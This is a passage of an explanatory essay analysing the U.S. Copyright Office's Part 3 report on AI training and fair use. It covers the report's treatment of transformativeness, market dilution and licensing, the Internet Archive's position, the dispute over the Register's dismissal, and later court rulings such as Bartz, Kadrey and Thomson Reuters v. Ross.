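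Part 3 cites the Archive's comments on a side issue, in a footnote about opting out. There the U.S. Copyright Office listed the Archive and BSA, a software trade group, among the commenters who saw merit in AI companies' voluntary opt-outs but didn't ask for a legal requirement. The Office didn't cite the filing in its fair use analysis, where it addressed the Archive's central claim in response to other commenters.

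The Copyright Office cited the Archive's lending case, partly in a way that helps libraries. The Second Circuit had ruled against the Archive but found its lending noncommercial, even though the lending may have improved the Archive's reputation. The Office used this finding to show that a nonprofit can benefit from a use without making it commercial.

### Judging training by its purpose

The Office came closest to the Archive's position on fair use when it said that training a generative foundation model (a general-purpose model that developers adapt to many tasks) on a large and diverse dataset "will often be transformative". It gave the example of Raymond Chandler's detective novel *The Big Sleep*, which people read for pleasure, while a language model trained partly on copies of it might translate emails or correct grammar. But transformativeness is considered under only the first of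 the four fair use factors, so "often transformative" is a much weaker claim than "generally fair".

The Office's method came largely from *Warhol v. Goldsmith*, which the Supreme Court decided in May 2023. Andy Warhol had made a series of portraits of the musician Prince from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. After Prince died in 2016, Warhol's foundation licensed one to a magazine publisher for an issue about him. The Court held that the first fair use factor favoured Goldsmith, because a portrait of Prince in a magazine about Prince served much the same purpose as her photograph.

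The Office concluded from this that courts should look past the immediate copying to its ultimate purpose. On this view, a training dataset is only as transformative as its planned use. Critics who think training is itself the relevant use reject this step. But the Office also pointed out that the court in HathiTrust had looked beyond the scanning to what the scans were for. Supporters of the Archive's position rely on that decision, so they will find it hard to object to the method.

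The Office considers training most transformative when the developer wants the model for research, or for a closed system that can't replace the originals. Its example was a model trained on social media posts, articles and books and then used for content moderation. At the other extreme, a developer might train an image model further on pictures from a popular animated series to produce pictures of its characters. Many uses fall in between. Training an audio model on recordings is modestly transformative at best if the model is used to make new songs for the same listeners, and more transformative if it is used to remove distortion from recordings.

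The U.S. Copyright Office then rejected two arguments for treating all training as transformative. One was the non-expressive argument, which the Archive had made in slightly different words. The Office replied that language models train on examples hundreds of thousands of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and learn how writers choose and arrange words across sentences, paragraphs and whole documents, which it called "the essence of linguistic expression". This is a strong answer to the claim that training takes only facts about language, but the Office limited it to models that generate expressive content or might reproduce copyrighted expression.

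The Office also rejected the comparison with human learning. It said a student can't rely on fair use to copy every book in the library for her own education; she has to buy or borrow them. It added that people remember what they read imperfectly, while training starts from perfect copies and produces a model that can write at superhuman speed. The same objections apply to Routhier's line about letting the robots read, although a library that owns its books has already met the requirement to buy or borrow them, which leaves the objection about speed.

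The Office was more accommodating about the amount copied. It thought Google had a better reason to copy whole books than AI developers have, because full-text search can't work without the full text. But it accepted that many generative models may need large numbers of entire works. It also accepted that copying them could be reasonable if the purpose is transformative, especially if the developer has effective safeguards against giving users the copied text.

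### Market harm

The Office disagreed most sharply with the Archive's allies over the fourth fair use factor. EFF and Authors Alliance had wanted to count only harm to the market for the copied work. The Office admitted that it was entering "uncharted territory", but decided that market dilution counts too, because the statute refers to any effect on the potential market. It reasoned that if thousands of AI-generated romance novels go on sale, readers will probably buy fewer of the human-written ones the model was trained on.

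It also cited a man whom prosecutors had charged with collecting more than $10 million in royalties by fraudulently streaming thousands of AI-generated songs. That money came out of pools that would otherwise have gone to other musicians. Because the streams were fake, the example is better evidence of the harm from fraud than of the harm from training.

Market dilution is also hard to attribute to the copying. Suppose a company trains a model only on romance novels whose authors it has paid, and the model's books then fill the online shops. Other romance novelists may lose just as many sales, although nobody has copied their work. To win on this theory, a novelist ought to show that copying her books, or books like hers, made the model's books more numerous or more appealing than they would otherwise have been.

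Techdirt's *The Copyright Office Issues a Largely Disappointing Report on AI Training* (2025) argues more broadly that the Office, like the Supreme Court in *Warhol* and the Second Circuit in the lending case, let worries about market harm outweigh the value of a new use, often on dubious evidence. It also faults the Office for ignoring the First Amendment. The complaint about evidence seems right for dilution, since the Office relied heavily on predictions. But the Office had to consider market harm in some form, because Congress made it one of the four fair use factors.

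The Office also counted lost licence fees as market harm. This invites circular reasoning, because an owner can always claim to have lost the fee for the use in dispute. Courts avoid this by counting only fees from markets that are traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. The Office thought that such markets exist or are likely for some material, including stock photographs, national news, and the catalogues of major record companies and film studios. In its view, the fourth factor will weigh against unlicensed training where developers can get the licences they need.

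Finding and paying the owners of blog comments, online reviews and family photographs may cost more than the material is worth for training. If nobody can overcome such barriers, the Office said, there is no functioning market to harm and the factor may favour fair use. The Archive's practical objection to licensing the open web therefore fared fairly well, although the Office credited it to others. The same reasoning helps the Archive less with books, and may help it less each year if publishers and authors sign more licences.

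### Access, monopoly and libraries

The Archive wanted lawmakers to judge every proposal by its effect on public access to knowledge. The U.S. Copyright Office found strong claims to public benefit on both sides, but it couldn't conclude that unlicensed training had further copyright-related benefits that would change the balance. Researchers had documented that more and more websites were restricting crawlers, and the Office suggested in a footnote that unlicensed training could instead leave the public with less information online. It wrote this in May 2025, months before the reports that newspapers were blocking the Wayback Machine.

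The Office responded to the fear that licensing would entrench the largest companies by saying that licensing is always easier for those with more money, and that antitrust law is the better tool for competition problems. That is a reasonable answer for a judge deciding a fair use case, but a less satisfactory reply to the Archive, which was also advising on what Congress should do. Congress can consider competition when it decides whether to require licences.

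Some of the Office's analysis applies directly to libraries that supply data. Several copyright owners had complained about "data laundering", in which a company pays a nonprofit to build a dataset for research and then uses it commercially. The Office said that a nonprofit's status doesn't settle the matter, and that courts should look at the particular use and at who is paying whom. This test would pose little risk to a library that prepares web pages for historians. If the library sold the same dataset to an AI company, the Office would call the sale commercial, however the library spent the money.

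The Archive also wanted libraries to offer generative AI tools to their patrons. The Office identified a relevant risk, which exists no matter who trained the model. A model consists largely of numbers called weights. If the weights have memorized substantial parts of protected works, anyone who copies the weights may be infringing copyright, unless a defence such as fair use applies. The Office cited research that found one model had memorized at least 1 per cent of its training data, which contained over 200 million documents. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a court refused to dismiss a claim against a company that had only downloaded and used a model trained by someone else. A library that installs a free model on its own computers would be in a similar position, but only if the model has memorized protected text.

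### The ten thousand novels again

The Office's analysis would favour three of the four projects at the imaginary library with 10,000 novels. Counting words is close to the Office's clearest case of fair use, which is noncommercial research or analysis that doesn't let anyone reproduce parts of the works. The Office contrasted full-text search favourably with generative AI. The genre sorter is a closed system that nobody would use in place of a novel, so training it is highly transformative.

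The model that writes novels is much harder to defend. It trains on one type of work to produce more of the same type for the same readers, so its purpose is modestly transformative at best, and its output could dilute the market for fiction. If authors or publishers offered suitable licences, that would also count against the library. The Office weighed knowing use of pirated copies against fair use too, but the library bought its books. The library could improve its position by adding filters that block copied passages, and even more by using the model only for research and never publishing the novels.

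The Office declined to predict how courts would decide such intermediate cases. It expected some training to be fair use and some not to be, which does not clearly support the Archive's claim that the most disputed of the four uses is "generally" fair.

### Did the Office want new laws?

The Office and the Archive gave Congress similar short-term advice on AI training. Mondaq's *Copyright Office Stakes Out Position on Use of Works for AI Training* reports that the Office recommended no statutory licensing or other intervention at this point. The Office was especially wary of compulsory licences because industries come to depend on them and they are hard to undo.

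But the two had different reasons. The Archive thought developers generally didn't need licences, while the Office wanted to give voluntary licensing time to grow. According to the Disruptive Competition Project's *Ingesting the U.S. Copyright Office's AI Report*, the Office reserved statutory intervention for cases where licensing markets fail. If licensing stalled, the Office might ask Congress to act, and the Archive would presumably still object. The Office did reassure academic researchers who feared they couldn't afford licences, saying the projects they had described might well be fair use and so need no licence.

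In Part 1, the U.S. Copyright Office recommended a federal law on digital replicas. This is mostly compatible with the Archive's position, because the Archive had accepted that legislation might be necessary to fill gaps outside copyright. Copyright can protect a recording of a song but not the singer's voice, so a law against faking the voice would fill such a gap. The Archive's access principle would still apply to the drafting, since a carelessly drafted law might, for instance, make a library liable for preserving a satirical fake of a politician.

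Part 2 is also compatible with the Archive's view. In it, the Office argued that giving AI-generated content additional legal protection would undermine the goals of copyright if that content drowns out human work. The Office postponed its discussion of training data transparency to a planned Part 4, so Part 3 did not address the Archive's warning about badly drafted disclosure rules.

### The standing of Part 3

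The Office released Part 3 in May 2025 as a pre-publication text, saying it did so early because members of Congress and others had asked about it. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Weighs in on AI and Fair Use* (2025) reports that the release came a day after the Trump administration fired the Librarian of Congress, Carla Hayden, and a day before it reportedly fired the Register, Shira Perlmutter. In July, HHR Art Law's *Sneak Peak Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Version of Third Report* (2025) noted that it was not yet clear how far the text would become Office policy.

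Perlmutter sued over her dismissal. On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court refused to let the administration remove her for now. According to Law360's *Trump Loses Bid To Remove Copyright Office Leader For Now*, this left in place an order by the federal appeals court in Washington that lets her lead the Office while her case proceeds. Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal* reports that the administration has since asked the appeals court again to let it remove her.

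The Office originally promised a final version "in the near future" and said it expected no substantive changes. By February 2026 its web page had dropped the word "near", and no final version seems to have appeared by December. The delay makes little difference in court, where even a final report would have only persuasive force. It matters more for policy, because a new Register could revise the analysis before publishing it.

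### What the courts have held

The Bartz and Kadrey rulings came in June 2025, within weeks of Part 3. Both favoured the developers on training, but the judges disagreed about dilution. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup compared the authors' fear of competing works to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competitors. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria thought dilution could defeat fair use in many cases, but found that the authors suing Meta hadn't produced enough evidence of it.

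Neither judge laid down a rule for all training, because each ruled only on the uses and evidence in front of him, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* explains. Alsup also considered Anthropic's training separately from its central library of pirated books, and he didn't accept that keeping the pirated copies was fair. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, and Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, reports that the settlement won approval in July 2026. The settlement shows how expensive piracy can be, but it isn't a ruling that training requires a licence. In its response to Bartz, the Archive emphasized noncommercial copying, for which the Office thought fair use was strongest.

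The first appeals court to rule on AI training sided with a copyright owner. Thomson Reuters runs Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a court's opinion. A startup called Ross Intelligence used material derived from the headnotes to develop an AI search tool for lawyers. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, affirmed that this was infringement (Law360, *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*). *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that the case concerned 2,243 headnotes and that Ross had meant its system to compete with Westlaw. In Brinsa's reading, the court cared less about the model than about its purpose, an approach much like the Office's.

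Lawyers disagree about how far the decision reaches. Madigan (2026) argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, on the Copyright Alliance's website, that it threatens generative AI companies too. Mills goes further, saying it rules out fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. That reading is probably too broad, because the court took care to say that this was not a generative AI case (Law360, *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*).

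The ruling is nevertheless awkward for the Archive's argument. Ross lost even though its tool didn't produce text that competed with the headnotes as reading matter, and even though the trial court had found that Ross never made the headnotes available to the public. A library that trains a genre sorter on its own librarians' labels is still in a good position, because it isn't competing with the novelists. But if it copied the labels and summaries from a commercial catalogue to build a rival one, it couldn't safely rely on the fact that only a machine had processed them.
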